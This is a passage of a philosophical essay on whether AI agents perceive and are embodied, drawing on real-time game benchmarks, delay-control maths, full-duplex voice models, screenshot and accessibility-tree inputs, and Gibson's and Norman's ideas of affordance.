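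*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, an early set of such environments for language models. The agent crosses lanes of traffic in Freeway, eats apples that soon disappear in Snake, and prepares dishes in Overcooked with a scripted partner that doesn't wait for it. The games measure time in tokens because a model's writing time is almost proportional to the number of tokens it writes, and token counts don't depend on the hardware. A game advanced after every 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the setting.

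An agent that planned at length averaged 0.92 out of 1 on the slowest clock and 0.05 on the fastest. In one game it crashed its snake into a wall because it followed a plan made for a position the snake had already left. A reactive agent, which had to answer within every step, coped with the faster clocks but fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Wen and colleagues then ran two models side by side and let the fast one read the slow one's unfinished reasoning, so the pair, if it counts as one agent, could act before it had finished reasoning. The pair averaged 0.90 on the slowest clock and 0.58 on the fastest.

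### A better player that loses when the game keeps moving

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures time in seconds. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game: Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (an obstacle run), River (steering and shooting) and Bird (timing the flaps of a bird's wings). The model receives a text description of the game and a list of legal actions. While it chooses, the game keeps applying the model's last control, so Mario may keep running towards an enemy. Pan and colleagues also ran the same tasks with the game paused during every response. Scores from 0 to 100 measure progress towards a target for each game.

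GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took 18.97 seconds per response on average. Jev, which scores a list of ready-made choices, took 0.52 seconds. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six, but when the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. The models, rules, legal actions and starting conditions were the same in both comparisons, which differed only in the clock and the information the models received about it.

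Dynamical theorists should welcome this result, because it shows that an agent's performance can depend on the model and the game together, in a way that the model's choices in a paused game could not reveal. The result gives less support to the claim that coupling makes a mind. Jev is better coupled to a running game of Snake than GPT-6.1-sol is, but few people would take that as a reason to say Jev has more of a mind.

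Speed wasn't enough either. Of the thirteen models that Pan and colleagues tested without adapting them to the games, the best averaged 16.62 and took 0.82 seconds per response, while one that answered in a quarter of a second averaged only 7.42. An answer also has to be good, and it has to suit the moment when it takes effect. Pan and colleagues distinguish the latency of a response from the age of an action, which runs from the observation to the moment the action is applied and includes any wait for the game's next tick. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe at the time of the observation. But the response took 824 milliseconds and the game moved every 667, so the snake moved down a row before it turned, and it hit a deadly object.

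Pan and colleagues also had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games. It tried other moves in paused copies of the same situations and wrote short instructions for Jev to follow next time. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help from the slower model during play. A footballer can similarly study a recording of last week's match, but she can't go back and retake a missed penalty.

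### How much a delay costs

A simple controller shows what delay does by itself. Let x be an error, such as how far a bicycle has drifted from the middle of its lane. If the rider steers back at a rate proportional to the error, dx/dt = −k·x, the error shrinks for any positive k, and a larger k shrinks it faster. Now suppose that she responds to the error as it was τ seconds ago:

dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ).

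If k is small, the bicycle still drifts back to the middle, but if k is large, the rider is still steering left after the bicycle has crossed the middle, so she overshoots and then corrects too late in the other direction. At the boundary between these two cases, the bicycle swings from side to side by a constant amount. Substituting x = cos(ωt) shows that such a swing fits the equation when ω = k and kτ = π/2. The rider is stable only while kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57, because above that value the swings grow instead of dying away.

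The largest allowable k is then π/(2τ). This is about 3.0 per second with Jev's delay of 0.52 seconds, and about 0.08 per second with GPT-6.1-sol's delay of 18.97 seconds. Without any delay, a rate of 3.0 per second would remove 95 per cent of an error in one second, while the slower rate would take about 36 seconds. A controller with GPT-6.1-sol's delay must correct its errors very gradually, or its corrections will become the main source of error.

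Updating in steps causes a different and often smaller problem. Suppose a controller measures the error every T seconds, responds at once, and holds the correction until the next measurement. Then

x(n+1) = (1 − kT)·x(n),

and the error dies away as long as kT is below 2. If the controller also needs the whole interval to work out its response, each correction arrives one interval late. The equation becomes x(n+2) = x(n+1) − kT·x(n), and the limit drops to kT < 1. For an interval of 0.52 seconds, the largest k is about 3.8 per second with steps alone and 1.9 with steps and delay. Steps alone are thus less of a handicap here than a continuous response that lags by the same 0.52 seconds, for which the limit was 3.0.

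Unlike this controller, a language model playing Mario can predict. If it knows how fast Mario runs, it can choose a jump for the place he will have reached when the jump takes effect. This may be easy half a second ahead, but it is usually hopeless nineteen seconds ahead in a game with moving enemies. Bird may be an exception, since Jev scored no worse with the game running than with it paused. Pan and colleagues suggest that Bird may withstand moderate time pressure because its interface lets a model plan a series of flaps in advance, though they did not test that explanation separately. Human nerves also delay signals, and people catch balls partly by predicting where the balls will land, so delay alone can't disqualify a system from having a mind.

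### Training a model to act in time

Training only in a world that waits does not reward a model for acting quickly. Schneider and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by trial and error on Frogger and Snake, and changed the usual method in three ways. They let the game continue during training without waiting for the model. They gave the model each new game state while it was still reasoning, instead of only after it had acted. They also started with a long interval between updates and shortened it step by step.

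They added the changes one at a time on Snake. The scores below are for the same kind of tasks the model had trained on. The maximum score is 1, and the update interval is measured in tokens.

| Training | Interval of 200 | Interval of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous game | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| With a moving game | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| With new observations during reasoning as well | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| With a gradually shorter interval as well | 0.94 | 0.85 |

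Training in a moving game raised the model's score from near zero to slightly over half the maximum at the shortest interval. Providing new observations during reasoning made a large difference at 200 tokens but a small one at 50, perhaps because 50 tokens leave little reasoning for an update to improve. Each row builds on the one above, so a different order might have divided the gains differently. The gradual schedule also helped less on a Snake task that the model hadn't trained on, raising the score only from 0.57 to 0.60 at the shortest interval.

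Schneider and colleagues separate logic errors, in which the agent makes a bad move, from real-time errors, in which the world changes and the agent loses because it hasn't moved. They tested models on a Frogger task kept out of training, in which the frog must cross a road and return. At the shortest interval, the model trained in a synchronous game lost every time to a real-time error because it stayed in the traffic while it reasoned. A model that had to answer within every interval never lost that way, but it stepped into cars or made other bad moves in 75.8 per cent of games. The model with all three changes won 69.3 per cent of games, and its losses included both kinds of error.

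These results suggest that the inability to perceive while thinking is not inherent to language models. The same small model could take in a new state partway through its reasoning once the harness supplied it, and training taught it to use what it received. But Schneider and colleagues tested only one model, in two-dimensional games with a handful of possible moves and small boards, such as one of ten squares by six, and they measured time in tokens. RealtimeBench also uses simple games and describes them in text, so it leaves out the time and mistakes that seeing would add. A model that can dodge cars on a small board may still be far from able to cope with a kitchen where the milk is boiling over.

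### Models that listen while they speak

Conversation is a richer setting that doesn't wait. People interrupt, hesitate and murmur agreement while somebody else is talking, and older voice systems could do little of this. *Interaction Models*, the AI company Thinking Machines' announcement of a 2026 research preview, says that in the usual arrangement, until a model finishes generating, "its perception freezes" unless someone interrupts it. This is close to the dynamical theorist's complaint. The company's model instead alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and producing 200 milliseconds of output, in chunks the company calls micro-turns.

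A user might ask a voice system to count her push-ups aloud. According to Thinking Machines, a system that waits for sounds might answer "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, because a push-up isn't a spoken cue. The company's own model watches the video and can speak when something changes. On a test of how quickly systems take their turn in conversation, the company reports 0.40 seconds for its model and 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 at its lowest reasoning setting. It also reports that continuous sound and video quickly fill the context window, and that its larger models are too slow to run at this pace.

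OpenAI released a comparable system, GPT-Live, to the public in July 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a voice model that takes in sound while producing it and decides many times per second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), explains that earlier versions relied on a turn detector, a small program that guessed when the user had finished and only then let the large model start. Guessing too early cut the user off, and guessing too late made the reply feel sluggish. GPT-Live has no turn detector in the audio path.

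The model speaks and listens without taking turns, but ChatGPT's chat window and some of its safety software still need separate messages. A server therefore works out from the overlapping speech who said what and divides it into turns afterwards. Uberti and Malkani describe the newest message as provisional, because its words and even its speaker may change as more sound arrives.

Both companies hand difficult work to a second model in the background. When GPT-Live launched, its second model was GPT-5.5. A user who asks GPT-Live to find a train can keep chatting while the search runs. The part that talks to her responds continuously, but the part that searches probably still works through an ordinary loop of requests and results. The work is divided, as it was between the fast and slow models that Wen and colleagues paired, so how fully the system is coupled to its surroundings depends on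 which part one examines.

### Short turns and the rhythms of the brain

In *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, Goedecke objects that such a model can't literally listen and speak at the same time. Like every language model, it is either reading tokens or producing them, and it switches between the two in tiny chunks. Thinking Machines agrees about the mechanism, and contrasts the concurrent streams of human perception with the "single interleaved token sequence" that the model receives. Outsiders can't easily judge how far OpenAI's model differs because, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes, the company hasn't disclosed the details of its architecture or its latency.

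Goedecke is right that short turns are still turns, but shortening them reduces how much can happen before the model next takes in its surroundings. In a conversation, 200 milliseconds is about the length of a syllable, so little is lost. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, so a model working in 200-millisecond turns would have two of them in which to notice it, decide and move. As with the controller, whether turns matter in practice depends on the speed of whatever the agent is dealing with. The remaining objection is one of principle, that a mind's contact with the world must be continuous.

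A possible reply is that brains have steps too. VanRullen and Koch (2003), in *Is perception discrete or continuous?*, argued that a continuous translation of the world into conscious perception can't satisfactorily explain many experimental findings, and that brain rhythms could supply a series of separate moments. VanRullen (2016), in *Perceptual Cycles*, describes that conclusion as tentative, since hard evidence was lacking at the time, and reviews later studies. He combined ten experiments from his own laboratory, in each of which 9 to 18 people saw the same stimulus repeatedly while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. What they reported seeing depended partly on where a brain rhythm was in its cycle just before the stimulus appeared. The effect was greatest for rhythms of about 7 and 11 cycles per second, whose cycles last roughly 140 and 90 milliseconds, not far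 from Thinking Machines' 200 milliseconds.

The numbers make the resemblance look stronger than it is. VanRullen distinguishes rhythmic perception, in which a person perceives better at some points in the cycle than at others, from discrete perception, in which experience divides into separate snapshots. He thinks they differ in degree, but most of the evidence is for rhythmic perception. The point in the cycle accounted for only about 10 to 20 per cent of the trial-to-trial variation in what people perceived, although he adds that noisy measurements may hide a larger effect. He also rejects the older idea of a single frame rate for the whole brain, because different rhythms seem to affect different tasks.

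Hearing, the sense that matters most for a voice model, fits the reply worst. VanRullen, Zoefel and Ilhan (2014), in *On the cyclic nature of perception in vision versus audition*, report that attempts to find similar cycles in hearing were largely unsuccessful. For vision, a review of the newer methods, *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition*, points out that sampling in windows of 100 to 200 milliseconds should blur fast-moving objects, yet people usually see them sharply. Even if vision did come in snapshots, the brain wouldn't be alternating between looking and acting, since a cyclist's muscles keep working while light reaches her eyes.

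The evidence doesn't show that brains take turns as language models do, but it does create a problem for anyone who rules out software minds because they update in steps. If human perception is discrete, that rule would exclude people too, and nobody has yet shown that it isn't. Not all theories in the 4E family require continuity, either. Weinstein and colleagues' enactivist-inspired model, for example, has discrete transitions. A dynamical theorist could still insist that a mind must change continuously in the strict mathematical sense. Updating in steps would then be a principled reason to exclude every browser agent, along with any robot that has a digital controller. But the voltages in a computer chip also change continuously, and it is the program running on the chip that updates in steps. The theorist would have to explain why the brain's continuous activity counts towards having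 a mind and the chip's doesn't.

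## Seeing through screenshots, element lists and text

An agent knows a web page only through what the harness sends to the model, usually a picture of the screen, a text list of the things on it, or the code behind it. This is little compared with what a person gets, who can also hear a chime and feel the mouse in her hand. Calling the agent's perception thin can mean that too little information gets through, or that the agent lacks some senses altogether. Better engineering might fix the first problem without fixing the second.

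### One form in three versions

Suppose the booking page has a field for the travel date, a tick box for first class, and a grey Continue button that does nothing until the user enters a date. A cookie notice covers the button.

To send the form as pixels, the harness captures the whole screen and often shrinks the picture. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) reduced desktop screenshots from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 1,280 by 720, which leaves 44 per cent of the pixels. The model responds with an action, such as a click 640 pixels across and 378 down. The picture shows what a sighted user would see at that moment, including the button's grey colour and the notice on top of it. It leaves out anything below the edge of the window, and the model has to work out from the picture where to click. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents on desktops, phones and the web, uses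 screenshots as its main input because they are available everywhere, even when an application provides no clean data about its parts.

The second version is the accessibility tree, which the browser or operating system builds for screen readers and other assistive software. The harness writes it out as text, roughly like this:

```
[11] textbox "Travel date", required, focused
[12] checkbox "First class", not checked
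[13] button "Continue", disabled
[14] dialog "Cookies"
[15] button "Accept all"
```

With a numbered list of the page's elements, the model can specify a click on element 15, and the harness locates that element on the screen. The list gives each element's role, name and state, but not its colour, and it doesn't show that a cookie notice is covering the Continue button.

The third version is HTML, the code from which the browser draws the page:

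```
<label for="d">Travel date</label>
<input id="d" type="text" required>
<button disabled>Continue</button>
<div class="cookies" style="z-index:10">...</div>
```

Here the last line does contain a clue about the notice, because "z-index" controls which elements lie in front of others. HTML keeps most of what the browser uses to draw the page, but the model has to work out how the page would look. HTML is also long. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a single field for a parcel's weight that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the accessibility tree.

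How much a tree contains depends on the harness and the website. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) shows one page as both a rich tree, which records details such as which element has the focus and which buttons open menus, and a simple tree, which omits most of this. The rich tree is harder to train on because it is longer. One link in the rich tree has no name. This problem is common because many sites don't fully follow the accessibility guidelines. An agent that relies on the tree knows that the link exists but not what it is for.

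### Which version works best

Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a model small enough to run locally, on 358 desktop tasks in *A11y-Compressor*. It completed 7.0 per cent with screenshots and 15.6 per cent with the accessibility tree, counting a task as completed if either of two attempts succeeded. In one task, a privacy notice blocked a flight booking form. The model recognised the notice in screenshots but its clicks missed, while with the tree it tried to use the form behind the notice. The researchers then rewrote the tree to separate such notices from the background, group elements by region and remove repetitions. The new version used about 22 per cent as many tokens, and success rose to 20.7 per cent.

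Stronger models are better at clicking in the right place. In *ProjGuard* (2026), GPT-5.2 did equally well with screenshots alone and with the accessibility tree added, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 6.5 percentage points from the tree. But generating the tree and passing it to the model usually makes tasks much slower, according to *OSWorld-Human* (2025).

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, compared the tree with HTML on 330 office tasks, such as ordering items and sorting lists. For GPT-5.1, the average input was 6,720 tokens with the tree and 56,653 with HTML. The table below gives success rates in per cent from all three comparisons. The tests differ, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

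| Model and source | Screenshot | Tree | Tree and screenshot | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B (Takeshita and colleagues) | 7.0 | 15.6 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 (*ProjGuard*) | 59.0 | – | 59.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (*ProjGuard*) | 61.5 | – | 68.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Enomoto and colleagues) | – | 52.4 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning (Enomoto and colleagues) | – | 55.8 | 59.7 | 73.3 |
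| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning (Enomoto and colleagues) | – | 46.4 | – | 27.6 |

The two stronger models in that comparison did much better with HTML, while the small gpt-oss-20b often named elements that didn't exist. Enomoto and colleagues also counted clicks that failed because another element covered the target. These failures were rarer with HTML, especially for the stronger models, perhaps because the models used the stacking numbers to work out which element was in front. If so, a model can learn that one element covers another without seeing either.

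Harnesses often send a model both a screenshot and a text version of the screen, and the two can disagree. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took real web pages and changed a label in the text while leaving the picture alone. In one case, a control labelled "Reservations" in the picture became "Budget Truck" in the text. Seven models read 85 to 93 per cent of the labels correctly from the picture alone. When they also received the altered text, they gave the altered label for 30 to 75 per cent of the labels they had read correctly. They followed the text less often for icons and switches.

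This also happens without any editing. Zhang and colleagues found 225 mismatches on 38 live websites, some of them because a clock or counter had changed after the code was captured but before the screenshot was taken. In those cases, models followed the old text up to 88 per cent of the time. The test counts the screenshot as correct by definition, which is reasonable here because it was newer and showed what a user would see.

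### Whether a delivered picture counts as perception

According to O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory, perceiving depends on a practical grasp of how input changes as the perceiver moves. A screenshot arrives complete, and nothing in it changes when the agent moves, so on this theory receiving one isn't perceiving, however sharp the picture is.

This is true of a single screenshot, but an agent receives a series of them and causes many of the changes between them. If it scrolls down by d pixels, whatever was at (x, y) moves to (x, y − d), and new rows appear at the bottom. If it zooms in by a factor z around the point (a, b), whatever was at (x, y) moves to (a + z(x − a), b + z(y − b)). These rules hold whatever the page contains, much as the outline of any table changes in a regular way when someone walks around it.

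Hovering over a question mark may bring up an explanation, and clicking a menu button brings up a list. These changes follow rules too, but a designer chose them, and the same movement may do nothing on another site. Knowing what a menu does is more like knowing that a particular door opens inwards than like knowing how things look from different angles.

The rules for how the view changes are also simpler in scrolling than in walking, so scrolling reveals less about depth. When someone walks past a hedge, the near leaves shift against the field behind it, and she can use this to judge how far away things are. On a web page, nearly everything moves by the same amount. There are small exceptions, such as a cookie notice that stays still while the page moves underneath. An agent could discover by scrolling that the notice is in front of the page.

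However, the theory requires a practical grasp of the rules, not just input that follows them. Enomoto and colleagues found that adding the previous four steps to the input raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 55.8 to 58.8 per cent. Adding nine steps gave the same result, as did recording only what changed at each of the nine, which used about a third as many tokens. Models can thus benefit from a record of change. But the record also shows a model what it has already tried, so the gain may have nothing to do with understanding how its movements affect its input.

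Zhang and colleagues, however, found that when a mismatch misled agents at the first step of a longer task, the agents recovered at most 3 per cent of the time. A person who misreads a sign often notices when the next thing she sees doesn't fit, and looks again. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) notes that the user or another program may have changed the screen between two screenshots, so an agent can't assume it caused every change.

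The objection is stronger against agents that read only text. A page's HTML usually includes content outside the window, and accessibility trees often do too, so scrolling may change nothing in the input. Such an agent has no viewpoint on the page. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 scored best with HTML in the comparison above. Doing a task well is therefore poor evidence of perception in the sensorimotor sense, and the theory's defenders never claimed it was good evidence. For their theory, the difference is contingent, because programmers decide whether an agent has a viewpoint and how its movements change what it receives.

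### What a screenshot every four seconds misses

If the harness takes a screenshot every 4 seconds and a website shows a notice for 2 seconds at a random moment, the agent has a one-half chance of catching it, because the notice must appear in the last 2 seconds before a screenshot. The agent would miss a one-second notice three times out of four. In general, when screenshots are T seconds apart, the chance of catching a notice that lasts D seconds is D/T, or 1 if D is at least T.

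An agent that takes a screenshot every 4 seconds has a one in two chance of missing a notice that lasts 2 seconds. If the notice appears three times at unrelated moments, the chance of missing it every time is (1/2)³, or one in eight. But if it comes back exactly every 4 seconds, the agent will see it in every screenshot or in none. Screenshots can also make a carousel seem to run backwards. If the carousel shows five offers for one second each, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, an agent that looks every 4 seconds will see 1, then 5, then 4.

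Ma and Narayanan argued that the poverty of digital environments is only a practical problem, citing the sampling theorem of Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon. According to the theorem, if a signal contains no frequencies above B cycles per second, samples taken more than 2B times per second determine it completely. One screenshot every 4 seconds is 0.25 samples per second, so the guarantee covers only frequencies below 0.125 cycles per second, or cycles longer than 8 seconds. This excludes the carousel, which completes a cycle in 5 seconds. A notice that appears and disappears abruptly fails the condition at any sampling rate, because sudden jumps contain arbitrarily high frequencies.

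The theorem also guarantees more than the agent needs. To catch a 2-second notice, the agent only has to look every 2 seconds, and it doesn't have to reconstruct the exact moment the notice appeared. A screen already shows a series of separate images, often sixty per second, so a harness that saved them all would miss nothing on it. Ma and Narayanan are therefore right that the gaps between screenshots are a practical matter, but the theorem isn't needed to show this. It is more useful for sound, which varies continuously. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can preserve frequencies up to 8,000 cycles per second, which is enough for intelligible speech, if a filter first removes anything higher.

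### Looking and listening between screenshots

Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, describe agents that take one screenshot every 3 to 5 seconds as blind and deaf between screenshots. Their Agent-Computer Observation Interface samples the screen about three times a second and, at each step, gives the model up to five frames in which enough pixels have changed. It also transcribes speech and has the model write a short description of what is new whenever it chooses an action. These descriptions stay in the context window, which the frames soon drop out of. In one task, the agent had to count how many of the five reviews in a rotating carousel mentioned the word "excellent". A screenshot could show only one review at a time, but the agent reached the right answer after three steps.

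Li and Shi tested AOI on DynaCU-Bench, their set of 100 browser tasks involving podcasts, meetings, carousels, disappearing notices and other content that moves or makes sound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 38 tasks with ordinary screenshots and 82 with AOI. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 21 to 69, and Fara-7B, a much smaller model, rose from 17 to 34. Gains for the models in the main comparison ranged from 17 to 48 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash, which Li and Shi added later, rose from 36 to 45, but this difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

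They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the parts of the system in stages:

| What the model received | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Screenshots and a record of earlier steps | 38 |
| The same, with a list of page elements and a clearer layout | 57 |
| Frames from between the steps as well | 58 |
| Transcribed speech as well | 64 |
| Its own descriptions as well, discarded after each step | 74 |
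| Its own descriptions as well, kept | 82 |

Nearly half of the 44-point gain came from the element list and layout, before the agent saw or heard anything more. The method of choosing extra frames hardly mattered. The agent solved between 56 and 58 tasks whether the frames were picked at a fixed rate, at random, by changed pixels or by a neural network that compares their content.

The descriptions added 18 points, more than the frames or the speech. In their abstract, Li and Shi attribute the value of the frames to turning them into lasting text, but in their follow-up, keeping the text played a smaller role. Writing a description and throwing it away added 10 points, though that difference could be chance, and keeping it added another 8. They examined ten tasks that the model solved only when it kept its descriptions, and an earlier description contained the necessary fact in just two.

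The results by task type make the explanation less clear. With descriptions, solved podcast tasks rose from 1 to 9 out of 10, phone calls from 4 to 9 and meetings from 4 to 10. These gains more than account for the 18-point rise. On screencasts, carousels, dashboards and disappearing notices, which depend on watching, the combined score fell from 37 to 35 out of 40. Describing the screen therefore helped mainly where the answer was in the sound. Perhaps having to describe the situation led the model to make better use of a transcript it already had.

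On twelve tasks with speech, OpenAI's voice model gpt-realtime-2 solved two when it received sound and screenshots, and eleven when it also received AOI's list of page elements. Without the list, it recognized the names and numbers almost perfectly but couldn't put them in the right fields. AOI's advantage may depend on how the tasks are built. In a separate check of twelve tasks using another speech program and real terminal recordings, Claude solved eleven with either AOI or ordinary screenshots.

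AOI collects frames for the agent's next scheduled look, whereas NightWatch, the system in Su and colleagues' paper, triggers a look when the screen changes. As motivation, they cite an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. The figure comes from Xu's *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), which measured ten tasks with one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found gaps from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. If the screen changes during the gap, a click that was correct when the agent looked can be wrong by the time it is made. An agent in *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) succeeded in 96 per cent of cases when the test replayed recorded events, but in only 29 per cent when its time to respond kept running out.

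NightWatch runs a small model with 0.8 billion parameters alongside the large one. The harness captures ten frames a second, and when a frame changes, the small model answers fixed questions about it, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the element the agent is about to click is still there. If the probability of an answer passes a set threshold, the harness interrupts the large model's reasoning, cancels its click or ends its wait early. In a colour-matching game, the large model took 5.8 seconds to choose a click on a cyan square, and by then the squares had moved. The small model gave a 97 per cent probability that the target was gone, so the harness cancelled the click, which would have landed on an orange square.

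On 100 OSWorld tasks, NightWatch cut the share of time that the agent wasted on idle waiting, half-loaded screens and outdated actions from 16.3 to 7.7 per cent, while the success rate stayed about the same. On the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that don't need sound, the success rate stayed at 34.7 per cent with a smaller model and rose from 39.5 to 44.2 per cent with a large one. That rise is only about two tasks, and results varied by four or five points between runs. Su and colleagues also rebuilt the ordinary fixed wait in their own system for another comparison, where it scored only 33.3 per cent. The evidence that NightWatch saves time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps agents succeed. Su and colleagues also ran AOI without its element list, and it scored 37.4 per cent, slightly below ordinary screenshots.

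### Senses that more frames cannot supply

Going from one frame every 4 seconds to ten per second gives a system forty times as many pictures but no sense of touch. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish external embodiment (interacting with the surroundings) from internal embodiment (monitoring and regulating one's own internal state). Models that combine text with images or sound can interpret the word "heat" without ever having felt warm, and according to the paper, work on such models has concentrated on external embodiment.

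As evidence that this matters, Kadambi and colleagues report that a model mistook a slightly rotated picture of dots for a constellation, although people easily see a human figure in it. They attribute the human ability partly to people's experience of moving their own bodies. Newer models do better on such pictures, though small rotations can still cause errors, and Kadambi and colleagues expect further training to help. The failure may therefore come from the models' training data rather than their lack of a body.

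An agent in a browser has no sense of touch or balance, but these senses would have nothing to detect there, because a web page has no weight or texture and nothing in it can fall over. They would be useful in a robot or a simulated body, where pressure and tilt sensors can supply the signals, so under the sensorimotor theory their absence is contingent. Kadambi and colleagues ask for more than such sensors, because they think signals from inside a body differ in kind from other data. An organism has to keep its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits to survive, so its signals about them differ from a temperature reading that an agent could safely ignore.

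Bodily self-sensing includes proprioception, the sense that tells a person where her limbs are without looking. The nearest thing for a software agent may be information about its own means of acting, such as where the pointer is, which field will receive the next keystroke and what is on the clipboard. *Desktop-Delta Bench* describes the state of a desktop as

s = (v, h, p, r, c),

where v is what is visible, h is hidden application state such as focus, selection and clipboard, p is saved files, r is running processes and c is the context of the task. A screenshot is a rendering of this state, o = R(s), and very different states can look almost the same. A saved document and an unsaved one may differ by a single character in the title bar. An agent about to paste something can't see in the picture what it will paste.

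A harness could easily include such facts in every observation, and an agent that can read a program's state directly could look them up. The agent would then get information about its own means of acting without looking at the screen, as a person does through proprioception. But proprioception also lets a person correct a movement while making it, whereas an agent's click is over before the model receives any new information. Dragging an object along a path would be closer to proprioception if the harness reported the pointer's position along the way and let the model adjust it.

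Some agents don't learn whether their actions ran. When NightWatch cancels a click on DynaCU-Bench, the agent receives a message that the action didn't run because the screen had changed. The OSWorld agent has no way to receive such a message, so the harness deletes the model's reply and sends a new screenshot. The agent then has no record that it tried to click. A person trying to reach for a cup would normally notice if her arm didn't move.

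Thin input alone is not a reason to deny that an agent perceives. A deafblind person can book a train on the same website with a braille display, which raises and lowers small pins to spell out a line of text. Her screen-reading software fills the display from the accessibility tree, the same source that many agents use, though she gets the text line by line and an agent gets it all at once. She clearly perceives the booking form and knows what she is doing with it, even though she cannot see or hear and receives only a narrow stream of text.

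A critic can reply that she has the senses the agent lacks. She feels the pins and the chair she is sitting on, and away from the computer she finds the kerb with a cane and recognises friends by their hands. This is a good reply, but the critic who makes it is no longer objecting that the agent gets too little information, only that it lacks bodily senses. A sensorimotor theorist can reply instead that she explores the page by moving her fingers and choosing which line comes next. An agent could do a little of this if a harness gave it one line of the tree at a time and let it move up and down. It would then receive less information than most agents do now but would come closer to what the theory requires.

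## Interfaces built for human hands and eyes

Designers fit a web page to a sighted person using a mouse, and a braille display then adapts it for fingertips. A railway's booking form, for example, may show the travel date as a small calendar, with a square for each day just large enough to click. An agent that clicks on Friday is using a layout made for hands and eyes that it doesn't have. Whether this connects the agent to a human body depends on what it means for an object to suit a body.

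### Affordances and signifiers

Gibson gave his fullest account of affordances in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). Affordances are relative to a body, but they aren't a matter of opinion. A pond's surface supports a water strider but not a horse, whether or not either animal notices.

In 1984 the psychologist William Warren measured one affordance by asking short and tall men which stairs looked climbable without using their hands. Both groups put the limit at a step about 0.88 times as high as their own legs were long, so whether a step affords climbing depends on its height relative to the climber's leg length.

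Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988, and designers began to say they had "added an affordance" when they drew a button. Norman objected that a screen already affords clicking at every point. The drawing adds a perceived affordance, the user's impression that clicking there will do something. He later called the visible mark a signifier. The grey of the booking form's Continue button is a signifier that clicking it will do nothing yet.

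An agent that reads the accessibility tree doesn't see that a control is greyed out, but the word "disabled" gives it the same information. Signifiers therefore depend on how a user perceives, while affordances depend on what the user can do. An agent can perceive a signifier without having the matching affordance. Takeshita and colleagues' small model, for example, could see the privacy notice but couldn't reliably click on it.

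### What a desktop takes from the human body

Most things on a desktop reflect some fact about the people who use it. The last column describes an agent that acts by writing screen coordinates.

| Element | Human fact behind it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Large buttons | A moving hand takes longer to stop on a small target | Writes the same few tokens for any size, but misses small buttons more often |
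| Menus along the screen's edge | The pointer stops there, so the hand can't overshoot | Gains nothing from the edge |
| Dragging | A hand can hold something while the arm moves | Gives a start point and an end point |
| Scrolling | Eyes see only a small area sharply, and a finger can turn a wheel | Gives a direction and a distance |
| Double-clicking | A finger can press twice quickly without moving | Issues one command, which the harness turns into two presses |
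| Folders and menus | People recognise names and places more easily than they recall them | Reads the names |

Paul Fitts worked out the effect of button size in 1954. In a common modern version of his law, the time T to reach a target of width W at distance D is

T = a + b·log₂(D/W + 1),

where a and b depend on the person and the device. For a button 40 pixels wide and 600 pixels away, the logarithm is 4. Widening the button to 200 pixels reduces it to 2, so the part of the time that depends on aiming is halved.

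The distance to a target makes no difference to an agent that clicks by writing coordinates such as "640, 378". The target's size still matters because the agent's clicks scatter. If the horizontal errors follow a bell curve centred on the target with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, about 95 per cent of clicks will fall within a 40-pixel width and about 68 per cent within a 20-pixel width. Large buttons therefore help both people and agents, but the agent's errors come from reading positions in a picture, not from stopping an arm.

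Double-clicking is harder for the agent. By default, Windows counts two presses as a double-click only if they come within half a second of each other. An agent that needs several seconds for each turn cannot do this with two separate clicks, so harnesses offer the double-click as a single action.

### Embodiment at second hand

These facts suggest an argument that agents are already embodied in a way, because they inherit a human body through the interface:

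1. Designers shaped desktops and web pages to fit human hands, eyes and memory.
2. An agent that uses them well has to act in ways that fit the same shape.
3. Acting in ways that fit a shape made for a body gives the agent a share in that body's relation to the world.

The first premise is true. The second is only partly true, since the agent can ignore the distance to a button and the edge of the screen. The third matters most philosophically, and two human cases raise doubts about it.

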